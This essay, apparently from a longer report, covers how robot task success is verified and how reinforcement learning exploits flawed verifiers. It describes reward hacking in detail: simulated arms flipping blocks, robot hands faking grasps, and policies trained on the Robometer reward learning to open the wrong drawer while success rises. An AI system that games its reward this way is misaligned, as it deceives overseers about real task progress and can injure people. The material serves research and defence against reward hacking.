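A *person* can mark a recorded run as a success or failure, pick the better of two runs, or take over while the robot is working. Wan and colleagues also describe reward sketching, in which someone draws a curve from 0 to 1 along a video's timeline to show how much of the task is done at each moment. People can judge any task, and they notice problems nobody thought to write down, such as the grandfather's tablets going into the bin with the scraps.

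But watching 1,000 ten-minute meals takes 167 hours at normal speed, and reviewers usually judge a run too late to stop a glass from breaking. Someone who stands by to take over can prevent the accident, but has to watch the whole time. Some systems reduce this work by having the robot request help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. People judging the kitchen robot from video would probably miss a hairline crack in a glass, and after forty meals they might also miss a fork on the floor.

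*Written rules* take effort to write but almost none to apply, as long as sensors supply the necessary facts. Software can check a rule about the distance between a knife and the nearest person many times a second, but it has to wait until the end of the run to check a rule about the empty table. Errors come from rules that leave something out and from wrong measurements. For example, if the camera can't detect a clear glass on a white tablecloth, the software will wrongly conclude that the table is empty.

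Language models can write such rules too. Eureka, one system in the survey, generates reward functions as code, trains a policy with each one, and keeps the functions whose policies do best on a separate measure of the task. Code-as-Monitor generates code to check a robot while it works, but tests only whether the code runs, so a check that measured the distance to the knife's handle instead of its blade would pass.

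*Trained models* are often vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. TOPReward gives a video a score based on the probability that such a model answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete. GVL shuffles the frames and has the model estimate how complete the task is in each, presumably so that the model can't simply give every frame a higher number than the last. These judgments are inexpensive and can be made throughout a run. The models typically err by confusing things that look alike on camera, such as a greasy plate and a clean one.

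The *policy's own signals* need the least extra computation, because the policy already produces most of them, and they can be available before the robot moves. If the policy plans to lift a plate and a moment later plans to push it away, the inconsistency may signal a problem. A system called SAFE trains a small predictor to predict failures from patterns inside the policy's network. However, these signals measure how certain or familiar an action is to the policy, not whether it works. A robot that learned from people who packed plates too tightly may register high confidence while it chips them, and a harmless new tablecloth may set off an alarm.

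### RoboReward and Robometer

A *reward model* is a trained verifier whose scores developers use to train or rank policies. It needs examples of failure to learn to recognize it, but most recorded robot data consists of successful demonstrations.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure from videos of successful runs by changing the instruction or cutting the video short so that the robot stops partway. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and no success if it is changed to cleaning the pot. Each example has a score from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. The team added real successes and failures from RoboArena that people had scored, and trained two models on 45,072 examples.

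They then tested 22 models on 2,831 examples with scores that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.665 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, GPT-5 by 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, by 0.906. These averages don't show how often a model gets the score exactly right. An average error of 0.665 could mean that the model is one point off in two-thirds of runs, or that it is usually right but sometimes calls a complete failure a success.

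The average also hides large differences between robots. RoboReward's error was 0.768 on the RoboArena runs and 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot. Accuracy in a real kitchen may be lower still, because the test probably leaves out many of the runs that are hardest to judge. Annotators confirmed or rejected a proposed score for each example, and the team discarded the examples they rejected.

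Robometer, a model by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), learns from failures without needing a score for them. The team trained it on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. For a successful demonstration, the target for progress is the share of the video that has passed, so it is 0.5 at the halfway point. This doesn't work for a robot that picks up a glass and then drops it, so for failures the model instead compares two recordings and learns which one shows the task done better. The team also made artificial failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards.

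On successful runs from scenes outside the training data, Robometer's predicted progress had a correlation of 0.94 with time. A version trained only to predict progress reached 0.93 but was much worse at telling good runs from bad ones. Liang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model orders every pair of runs correctly and 0 if it gets as many wrong as right. The progress-only version scored 0.31. Training on comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the larger RoboReward model. Without ties, 0.64 would mean that Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly.

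The team also used Robometer to detect failures in 100 runs of seven tasks. Its average F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means it caught every failure and never flagged a success. The score ranged from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel, but each task had only about 14 runs.

Robometer judges each run from eight frames. Over a ten-minute meal, these would be almost a minute and a half apart, so a glass could fall and roll out of sight between two of them. Liang and colleagues also say that the model has no direct information about forces or how firm a grip is, and that they did not train it to recognise dangerous situations.

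### Recognising danger

A reward model can score a run highly even if the robot nearly hurt someone. To judge danger, a verifier has to detect hazards such as handing a toddler hot coffee. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls avoiding such hazards semantic safety and describes it as covering innumerable commonsense constraints on working around people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests AI models on these constraints.

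For the second version, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used AI models to turn injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. In one scenario that would fit the kitchen robot's home, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her. The model being tested has to identify the most likely injury, how severe it would be, and whether the proposed action would reduce the risk. Five people supplied reference answers for each scenario, and the team removed scenarios where those answers differed too much.

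The best GPT, Claude and Gemini models named the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. They were worse at judging actions, with a top score of 74%. Accuracy also fell when the models had to recognise risks in videos, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop, but Google ran the study and used its own models to make the scenarios and videos, which may have helped Gemini.

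Models tested on the benchmark must also identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. In half a second, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 cm, the full distance the kitchen robot is supposed to keep between its knife and people.

In a third test, the models received an image and a rule about the robot's limits, such as how much weight it could lift, and had to point to suitable objects. Between 38.6% and 75% of their responses broke the rule. All these results come from models available in September 2025, and newer ones may do better.

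### Cost and credibility

Wan and colleagues use *availability* for how easily, early and often we can get a verdict, and *credibility* for how much we can learn about the task from a high score. They conclude that credibility falls as availability rises, which is why they called the survey "No Free Checker".

The roughly 150 works reviewed in the survey don't test this claim directly. The survey gives no numerical score for either property, so it can't show how closely the two are related. People come out as the most credible verifiers partly because researchers usually measure other verifiers by their agreement with people. The survey finds that researchers have least often established the credibility of trained models and policy signals. This reflects a lack of evidence about these verifiers, some of which may turn out to be accurate.

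Written rules don't fit the pattern well. In a simulator, a check on the final state is immediate and exact, and it takes almost no computation. Wan and colleagues accept that rules can take few resources and give the strongest guarantees of any method in their survey, if the measurements and assumptions are right. In a factory, a sensor that measures whether a part is straight may well be cheaper and more reliable than a tired inspector.

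Direct comparisons give mixed results. In Liang and colleagues' failure-detection test, a signal based on the policy's own uncertainty had an F1 score of 0.48. This was well below Robometer's score, which is consistent with the claim, but above the scores of GPT-5 mini (0.33) and another trained model, VLAC (0.16). Lee and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones, but Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models were generally worse than larger ones at recognising danger. So the claim is a good reason to test a verifier that uses little compute before relying on it, but not a way to predict which of two verifiers will be more accurate.

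### Checking a verifier

A buyer or developer can check any verifier against people in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of runs and have two people label each one without seeing the verifier's verdict. Record how often the two people agree, since no verifier can be expected to agree with both more often than they agree with each other.
2. Count false successes (failed runs that the verifier passed) separately from false failures (good runs that it rejected).
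3. Split the false successes by type of failure.
4. Give the number of runs and a confidence interval for each error rate.
5. Repeat the check on recordings from the place where the verifier will be used.

Suppose the kitchen robot's maker labels 400 meals and compares the labels with a trained model's verdicts.

| What happened | Meals | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
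| Everything went well | 300 | 21 | 7% | 5–10% |
| Robot left the table unfinished | 80 | 9 | 11% | 6–20% |
| Robot put a cracked glass in the rack | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30–70% |
| All meals | 400 | 40 | 10% | 7–13% |

The verifier agrees with people 90% of the time, yet it misses half of the cracked glasses, which could cut someone. The overall agreement rate is almost useless for detecting this problem, because it would have moved only between 87.5% if the verifier had missed every cracked glass and 92.5% if it had caught them all.

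Twenty cracked glasses are too few for a precise estimate. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side would take roughly 96 cracked glasses, which means labelling about 1,900 meals if one turns up in every 20. It would be easier to put cracked glasses in the rack on purpose and record the verifier's verdicts. This would measure how often the verifier misses a crack, but not how often cracks happen.

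Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a real case of this problem. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. They used AUROC to measure how well Robometer separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for all failures together, but 0.539 for runs that opened the wrong drawer.

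The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Wrong-drawer runs made up about 17% of failures, so the AUROC for the rest must have been about 0.91:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

The average looked good because most other failed runs made little progress and were easy to recognise. In a related set of drawer runs, Robometer's test for success accepted 89% of wrong-drawer runs but only 73% of real successes.

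The last step, repeating the check where the verifier will work, matters because the recordings and the mix of failures can differ there. Wan and colleagues report that one verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and AI-generated videos. Lee and colleagues found a difference that testing only on RoboArena would have missed. Removing the artificial failures from the smaller RoboReward model's training data did not affect its performance on RoboArena runs, but raised its average error on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450.

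Even if a verifier's error rates stay the same, a different mix of runs changes how likely its verdicts are to be right. Suppose that in a family's home 95% of meals go well, 4% end with an unfinished table and 1% with a cracked glass. The verifier listed in the table would agree with people 92% of the time, but 62% of the meals it rejected would have been fine. If the family got a warning for every rejected meal, they would probably soon stop reading the warnings.

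### Which errors matter for which use

The verifier in the example may be good enough for selecting training data. Out of 10,000 similar recordings, it would pass 7,450, of which 475 would be failures. Selection would therefore reduce the share of failures from 25% to 6%. The 250 cracked glasses still in the data are a problem, but a person could look for them in recordings that contain glasses.

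Comparing two versions of a policy can also work with an imperfect verifier. If a version's true success rate is *p*, the share of runs that pass is

*p* × (share of good runs passed) + (1 − *p*) × (share of failed runs passed).

As long as the two shares are the same for both versions, and the verifier passes good runs more often than failed ones, the better version gets the higher result. If the versions fail in different ways, the shares can differ and the worse version can score higher. Suppose version A succeeds at 85% of meals and leaves the job unfinished at the rest, while version B succeeds at 80% and puts a cracked glass in the rack at the rest. With the error rates from the table, the verifier passes A 81% of the time and B 84%. A maker who relied on these results would ship B, even though it succeeds less often and is more likely to hurt someone.

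Training on the verdicts is even riskier. If each pass earns one point, a robot averages 0.5 points for putting a cracked glass in the rack and 0.11 for leaving the table unfinished. A robot that struggles to finish could raise its score by rushing and cracking glasses. More accurate reward models trained better policies in Lee and colleagues' simulations, but high average accuracy doesn't rule out a judging mistake like this one. Luo and colleagues saw a similar shift towards the wrong drawer.

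A verifier that can stop the robot has to be right at every moment. If it gives one verdict per second and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, it will stop the robot about six times during a ten-minute meal. A less sensitive verifier would interrupt less often but would be more likely to miss a knife moving towards a hand. It also has to reach its verdict quickly enough for the arm to stop in time.

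Wan and colleagues put training and stopping in the same category because, in both, the robot's behaviour may come from a search that finds the verifier's mistakes. This clearly applies to training, but it applies to stopping only if developers trained the policy with that monitor or if software searches for actions the monitor will accept. The stricter standard is still right for a fixed policy that has never been trained against its monitor, but mainly because a single missed danger can injure someone.

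There is little evidence on whether current verifiers meet that standard. Wan and colleagues audited 13 datasets and test systems that researchers use to show that a verifier works. All 13 provide evidence about using a verifier to select data or compare policies, but only one also covers using it as a training reward, and none covers using it to stop a robot. ASIMOV, which isn't among the 13, tests when to intervene, but only on generated videos.

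## Testing whether training exploits the metric

A verifier that scores recorded runs accurately can still be a poor training reward, because training changes how the robot behaves. Even if a careful check on recordings finds few errors, reward hacking can occur when the robot learns to repeat behavior that the verifier wrongly rewards, making those errors common.

### Early examples

Reward hacking in robots has a long history, mostly in simulation. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a collection of about 60 cases from across AI. In one from 2017, a simulated arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

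In another case from 2017, people watched through a camera and gave feedback as a simulated hand tried to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the two, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In a third case, a bug in the simulator let a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

A real kitchen has no simulator bugs, but the kitchen robot could repeat the other two mistakes. Its reward for an empty table doesn't depend on where the dishes went, and it could stand between the camera and the plates it hasn't cleared.

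Better training can make exploitation of the metric worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four simulated environments with faulty proxy rewards and varied how capable the trained agents were. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a certain level, so a more capable kitchen robot could take a shortcut that its predecessor never took, even with the same reward function.

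### When a reward can be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁ is a policy's average return under the proxy and *J*₂ its average return under the true reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers what people care about.

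In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of clean rooms that is worse for the owner never scores higher than a better set. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as the omissions together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes.

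That example has only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. A trained policy can also act at random, which makes the definition much harder to satisfy. Suppose the kitchen robot can clear everything, clear the dishes but leave the food out, or do nothing. The family values these outcomes at 10, 7 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0, so both rank them in the same order. A robot that flips a coin before each meal and either clears everything or does nothing averages 5 on both scales. The family would rather have a robot that always clears only the dishes, which they value at 7, but the proxy gives that robot 4 and so ranks it below the coin-flipping one. To match the family's preferences over every such mixture, the proxy's scores must be spaced in the same proportions as the family's values.

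Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for policies that can choose actions at random at each step. If a proxy is unhackable over all such policies, then either it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. The result also holds over only the policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

The theorem means that nobody can prove an imperfect reward safe by inspecting it if the policy is flexible enough. It doesn't mean that training will find a harmful policy, or that the harm would be large if it did. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition of hackability also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, such as a policy that has a low proxy score but would be very good for people.

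The paper proves that for a finite list of policies, such as ten finished versions of the kitchen robot, there is an unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the true ranking. But checking whether a given proxy is unhackable requires the true reward, which the maker doesn't have. The paper therefore recommends limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing any policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

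### Errors in a learned world model

Some robots practise in a *world model*, a network that has learned to predict the result of each action. Even when the reward is correct, these predictions may be wrong. For example, if the kitchen robot's world model wrongly predicts that a greasy plate stays in the gripper during a fast swing, training will favour fast swings.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the earlier definition from rewards to world models. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment reverses that order. As with rewards, any sufficiently rich set of policies allows this, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or one of the two rankings is trivial. The paper also corrects the earlier theorem for finite sets of policies by excluding a special case, and shows that the same conditions don't guarantee an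 unexploitable world model.

It does offer a guarantee against large errors. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured as the share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. No two policies can then be in the wrong order by more than ε under both the model and reality, provided that

planning horizon < √(ε/δ),

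where the horizon is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. If the model misplaces at most 1% of probability and the designer accepts a reversal worth one step's full reward, the horizon can be up to 10 steps. Doubling it to 20 requires a model that is four times as accurate.

This is far too short for clearing a table. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 6,000 steps in ten minutes, for which the formula would require an error below about 1 in 36 million. The guarantee covers the worst possible case, so a less accurate model may work well in practice. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, while a robot's camera images and movements vary continuously. The result is still a reason for developers to check plans against the real robot often and to be more suspicious of long plans.

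### Training a robot to open a drawer

These theorems don't show how often training exploits a reward in practice. In their October 2026 preprint, Luo and colleagues tested this with the reward models Robometer and RoboReward. In the drawer task, the simulated arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. A run counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

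The team started from a policy that had learned only from demonstrations and trained it by reinforcement learning. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and Robometer scored each attempt from eight camera frames. As a control, the team trained the same starting policy in the same way but scored attempts by the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They trained each version five times and tested every resulting policy on the same 512 seeds, numbers that fix the random elements of a run.

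With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. Both rose in all five training runs. With the control reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. Three more training runs with each reward gave similar results.

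| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |

The policies run on the physical arm were trained only in simulation, and each row covers 120 trials. Wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled after training on Robometer but hardly changed after training on true completion. The difference between the two was 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25), so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not.

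RoboReward produced the same pattern. Lee and colleagues concluded from their training experiments that progress on their benchmark is a meaningful proxy for real-world usefulness. Luo and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since training on RoboReward did raise success. But a developer who looked only at accuracy and success would have missed that wrong-drawer failures rose about twice as much.

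### Why the usual checks passed

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Both checks passed here, even though Robometer's AUROC for wrong-drawer failures was only .539. Its overall AUROC was .850 because most of the other failures were easy to recognise.

Robometer could distinguish kinds of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. When Luo and colleagues rescored the recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell to between .01 and .02. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged .75, higher than the .60 average for runs that had opened the top one.

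A second study started from a policy that already had some training on reward models. In it, Robometer gave higher scores to runs where the robot opened the wrong drawer than to successful runs. These failures made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs out of nearly 21,000, although the overall AUROC was still .813.

The rise in success was misleading because successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased as other failures declined. Luo and colleagues compared each test seed before and after training in the second study. Across five training runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

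### Predicting which failures will grow

Training software often limits how much a policy can change. It maximises the average score minus a penalty of β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the new policy's distribution of runs differs from the starting policy's. A large β keeps the two distributions close.

Suppose run *i* has probability *q*(*i*) under the old policy, probability *p*(*i*) under the new one, and score *r*(*i*). The training software then maximises

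Σ *p*(*i*)·*r*(*i*) − β · Σ *p*(*i*)·ln(*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)),

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one run to another can't help, so *r*(*i*) − β·ln(*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)) must be the same for every run. Rearranging gives

*p*(*i*) = *q*(*i*) · exp(*r*(*i*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the average of exp(score/β) over all the old policy's runs. Adding up the runs that share an outcome gives the rule for the outcome as a whole:

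new share = old share × (mean of exp(score/β) for that outcome) / (mean of exp(score/β) for all runs).

The following example uses the real starting shares with invented scores and β = 0.5. For simplicity, all runs with the same outcome get the same score.

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| exp(score/0.5) | 4.06 | 3.32 | 1.49 |
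| Old share × exp(score/0.5) | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| New share, after dividing by the total of 2.19 | 32% | 21% | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures grow by half, although every one of them scores lower than every success, because their mean score is above the mean of all runs. That mean is 0.34 here because most runs fail and score badly. When β is large, exp(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β, so an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the mean of all runs and less common if it is below.

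Stronger optimisation can help or hurt, depending on which outcome has the highest score. With β = 0.05 and the same scores, 90% of runs succeed and wrong-drawer failures fall to 10%. If we swap the two scores, so that wrong-drawer failures get 0.7 and successes 0.6, the success rate first rises to 26% at β = 0.5, and a developer who watched only this early part of training would see steady improvement. The success rate then falls to 14% at β = 0.05, while wrong-drawer failures reach 86%.

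Luo and colleagues saw this collapse in a smaller setup, where the trainable part only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

The formula is exact only if the new policy reuses the old policy's behaviour in different proportions, but full training also creates new behaviour. From the starting policy's runs, the formula predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, and over eight training runs they rose by 10.2. For the control reward, it predicted that these failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, which was within the margin of error. So the formula is better at predicting which failures will grow than how much they will grow.

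### A check to run before training

Since the rule needs only the old policy's runs, a developer can apply it before training begins:

1. Run the current policy under the conditions planned for testing. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 runs.
2. Label each run as a success, a particular kind of failure, such as opening the wrong drawer, or another failure. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can watch the videos.
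3. Score every run with the reward model that will be used in training.
4. For each kind of failure, work out which runs it could replace, and compare its mean score with theirs. If the failure scores higher, expect training to make it more common, and change the reward first.

On the starting policy's drawer runs, wrong-drawer failures averaged .61, compared with .32 for all runs, so the check gives a clear warning. It gives the same warning on videos from the physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures averaged .59, compared with .34 for successes and .10 for all runs.

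Deciding which runs a failure can replace takes some judgment. In the team's second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy in place of the target, and those were the two outcomes to compare. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there.

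Before training, the team predicted that decoy stacks would increase only if the decoy, a cube of nearly the same red, was in the preferred position. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs. They fell from 18% to zero with the cubes swapped, and also fell to zero in a third arrangement that mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one. A developer who compared the scores of decoy stacks with those of all runs would have wrongly predicted an increase for the swapped cubes, because decoy stacks there scored .52 on average, above the overall mean of .34 but below the .73 for correct stacks.

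The choice of comparison also matters for the kitchen robot. In the earlier example of 400 labelled meals, the verifier passed 93% of good meals, 11% of unfinished ones and 50% of those with a cracked glass, or 74.5% overall. If a cracked glass could replace any other outcome, the right comparison is with the overall rate, and the check gives no warning because 50% is below 74.5%. But if the robot cracks glasses mainly when it rushes to clear a table it would otherwise leave unfinished, the right comparison is with unfinished meals, and the check gives a warning because 50% is far above 11%. A maker who isn't sure which case applies should make both comparisons and investigate if either gives a warning.

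The check's prediction was right in all nine studies that trained the whole policy, and the team made seven of these predictions before training. The nine studies share two tasks and one type of policy, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated successes.

The check can only find failures that someone has thought to label and that the current policy already produces. If the kitchen robot never cracks a glass in 300 test meals, there is no mean score for runs with cracked glasses to compare, and training could still make cracks common later. The maker could put cracked glasses in the rack by hand to see how the reward model scores them, and could repeat the check several times during training. The first check matters most for a weak policy, because when most runs fail and score badly, almost anything that looks like progress scores above the average.

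### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward without labels. The wrong-drawer runs got their scores because the arm moved an object that the instruction didn't name. So after each simulated run, software restores the saved scene for each of the eight frames, puts every unnamed object back where it started, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, they show it moving in front of an unchanged cabinet.

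This lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, and left successes almost unchanged at .61. Training on the repaired reward raised success in simulation by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion did. On the physical arm, 10.8% of trials ended in a wrong-drawer failure, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, training on the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

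Two simpler methods failed. Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back still led to more wrong-object failures, so the benefit came from the reset itself. The team also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. But the starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so almost every success lost its reward. After training, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 runs.

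The repair would be harder to use in a kitchen. "Open the middle drawer" refers to one object, but "clear the table" covers everything from forks to leftovers, so someone would have to list what the robot may move. Resetting unnamed objects also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a vase, the software puts the vase back before the reward model sees the scene, so the robot loses no reward for breaking it. A developer who uses the repair therefore needs a separate measure of damage. Even in the drawer task, the repair only stopped wrong-drawer failures from increasing, and they still made up about 16% of runs.

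These results come from a recent preprint with two simulated tasks and one to eight training runs per reward. Only the drawer task was also tested on a physical arm. The starting policies were small, specialised and mostly unsuccessful, unlike a product that already works nine times out of ten. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 29 settings in the smaller setup with 24 noise patterns, and never in the drawer task when the reward came from a third model, LIV. The study shows that success and a specific failure can rise together, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

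### Other defences and their costs

For a robot with one job, a small classifier trained on labelled runs may be the best option. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 drawer runs labelled by the simulator. They compared it with Robometer by using each to further train a policy that had already been trained with a reward model. Training on the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, while training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Training on the product of the two scores did no better than training on the classifier alone. Some of the labelled runs came from policies trained on learned rewards, so the classifier's training data probably included the mistake it needed to catch.

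The factory robot repeats one task all year, so collecting a few hundred labels would add little work. The kitchen robot's maker would need labels for many tasks and homes, and the main reason to use a general reward model is to reduce that work.

A *held-out judge* is a measurement that training never uses. In many cases it exposes reward hacking immediately. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy for a simulated assembly task using scores from a vision-language model. The scores rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task, which a check of true success would have shown. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a less obvious pattern with language models in 2023, summarised in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). The held-out score first rose with the training score, then fell as training continued. In the drawer experiment, true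 success never fell during full training, so a held-out judge would have helped only if it counted wrong-drawer failures separately. Judging each checkpoint also takes time, usually a person's.

Developers can also limit the optimisation by stopping early or penalising distance from the starting policy. This slowed the problem in the drawer task but didn't remove it. When training began from the policy with earlier reward-model training, a quarter of the training raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7 points. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points, so stopping early would have avoided most of the added failures but also given up most of the improvement.

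How the software measures distance from the starting policy may matter. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions, but small changes to many actions can add up and take an arm to a different drawer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead penalises changes in how often the policy visits each situation. This led to higher true reward in all the environments tested, and the paper proves that one version of the penalty improves the true reward under its definition of a proxy. Any such penalty relies on the starting policy being worth staying near, and can also prevent real improvements.

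Using several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested this on language models. Groups of reward models led to less reward hacking than single ones, especially when the members had differed since the first stage of training. But some kinds of hacking remained because every member made similar errors.

Robometer and RoboReward have this problem too. On the starting policy's drawer runs, RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of .95, the same as successes, and all runs an average of .79. Averaging the two models' scores would give wrong-drawer failures .78 and all runs about .56, so the check before training would still give a warning. Each extra model also adds to the compute needed to score thousands of runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute because the members share most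 of one network. However, members that share more are presumably more likely to make the same mistakes.

Another approach is to screen the experience a robot learns from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes software that checks each new step of experience whose reward is surprising. The software trains two copies of the robot's policy, one with the step and one without it, and estimates how well each would do by the robot's current standards. It discards the step if including it makes the estimate worse.

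In one test, a simulated arm could earn a large bonus by staying in a small region for 15 frames, which was unrelated to its task. Ordinary training led the arm to collect the bonus, while the screened version performed about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The method did similarly well on two other simulated bodies and four grid environments. But every check requires extra training and simulated runs, and the method needs an initial set of experience that contains no hacking. In the drawer task, someone would first have had to remove the wrong-drawer runs, which made up about one in seven.

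Research on language models suggests that even a few bad examples in the training data can matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking, before reinforcement learning began. Two models began to hack within 100 training steps and their true performance collapsed, while the other four hacked little or not at all. Nobody has shown the same effect in robots, but the method that Amin and colleagues used on real robots feeds runs from deployment back into training. If the kitchen robot's maker does this, a person should review the highest-scoring runs before each new round of training, because a successful exploit will be among them.

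## How performance targets change what workers and companies do

Metrics influence people as well as robots' control policies. If a plant sets its factory robot a target of drilling 90 parts an hour, workers have to fill the bin and take away the drilled parts at that pace. If the robot's maker wins contracts by showing how seldom the robot needs help, the maker's staff have a reason to undercount that help. The best evidence on workers comes from warehouses, and the clearest precedent for manufacturers comes from self-driving cars.

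### Injuries in robotic warehouses

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, mobile robots carry shelves to workers who stand at fixed stations and pick out the items. This spares workers miles of walking but lets managers set higher targets. Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation based on leaked company records, reports that workers who had picked about 100 items an hour were expected to pick as many as 400 at robotic sites.

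Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared robotic and conventional sites using annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made workers miss days of work, and 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and strains. The team also read thousands of unverified online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), people at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high.

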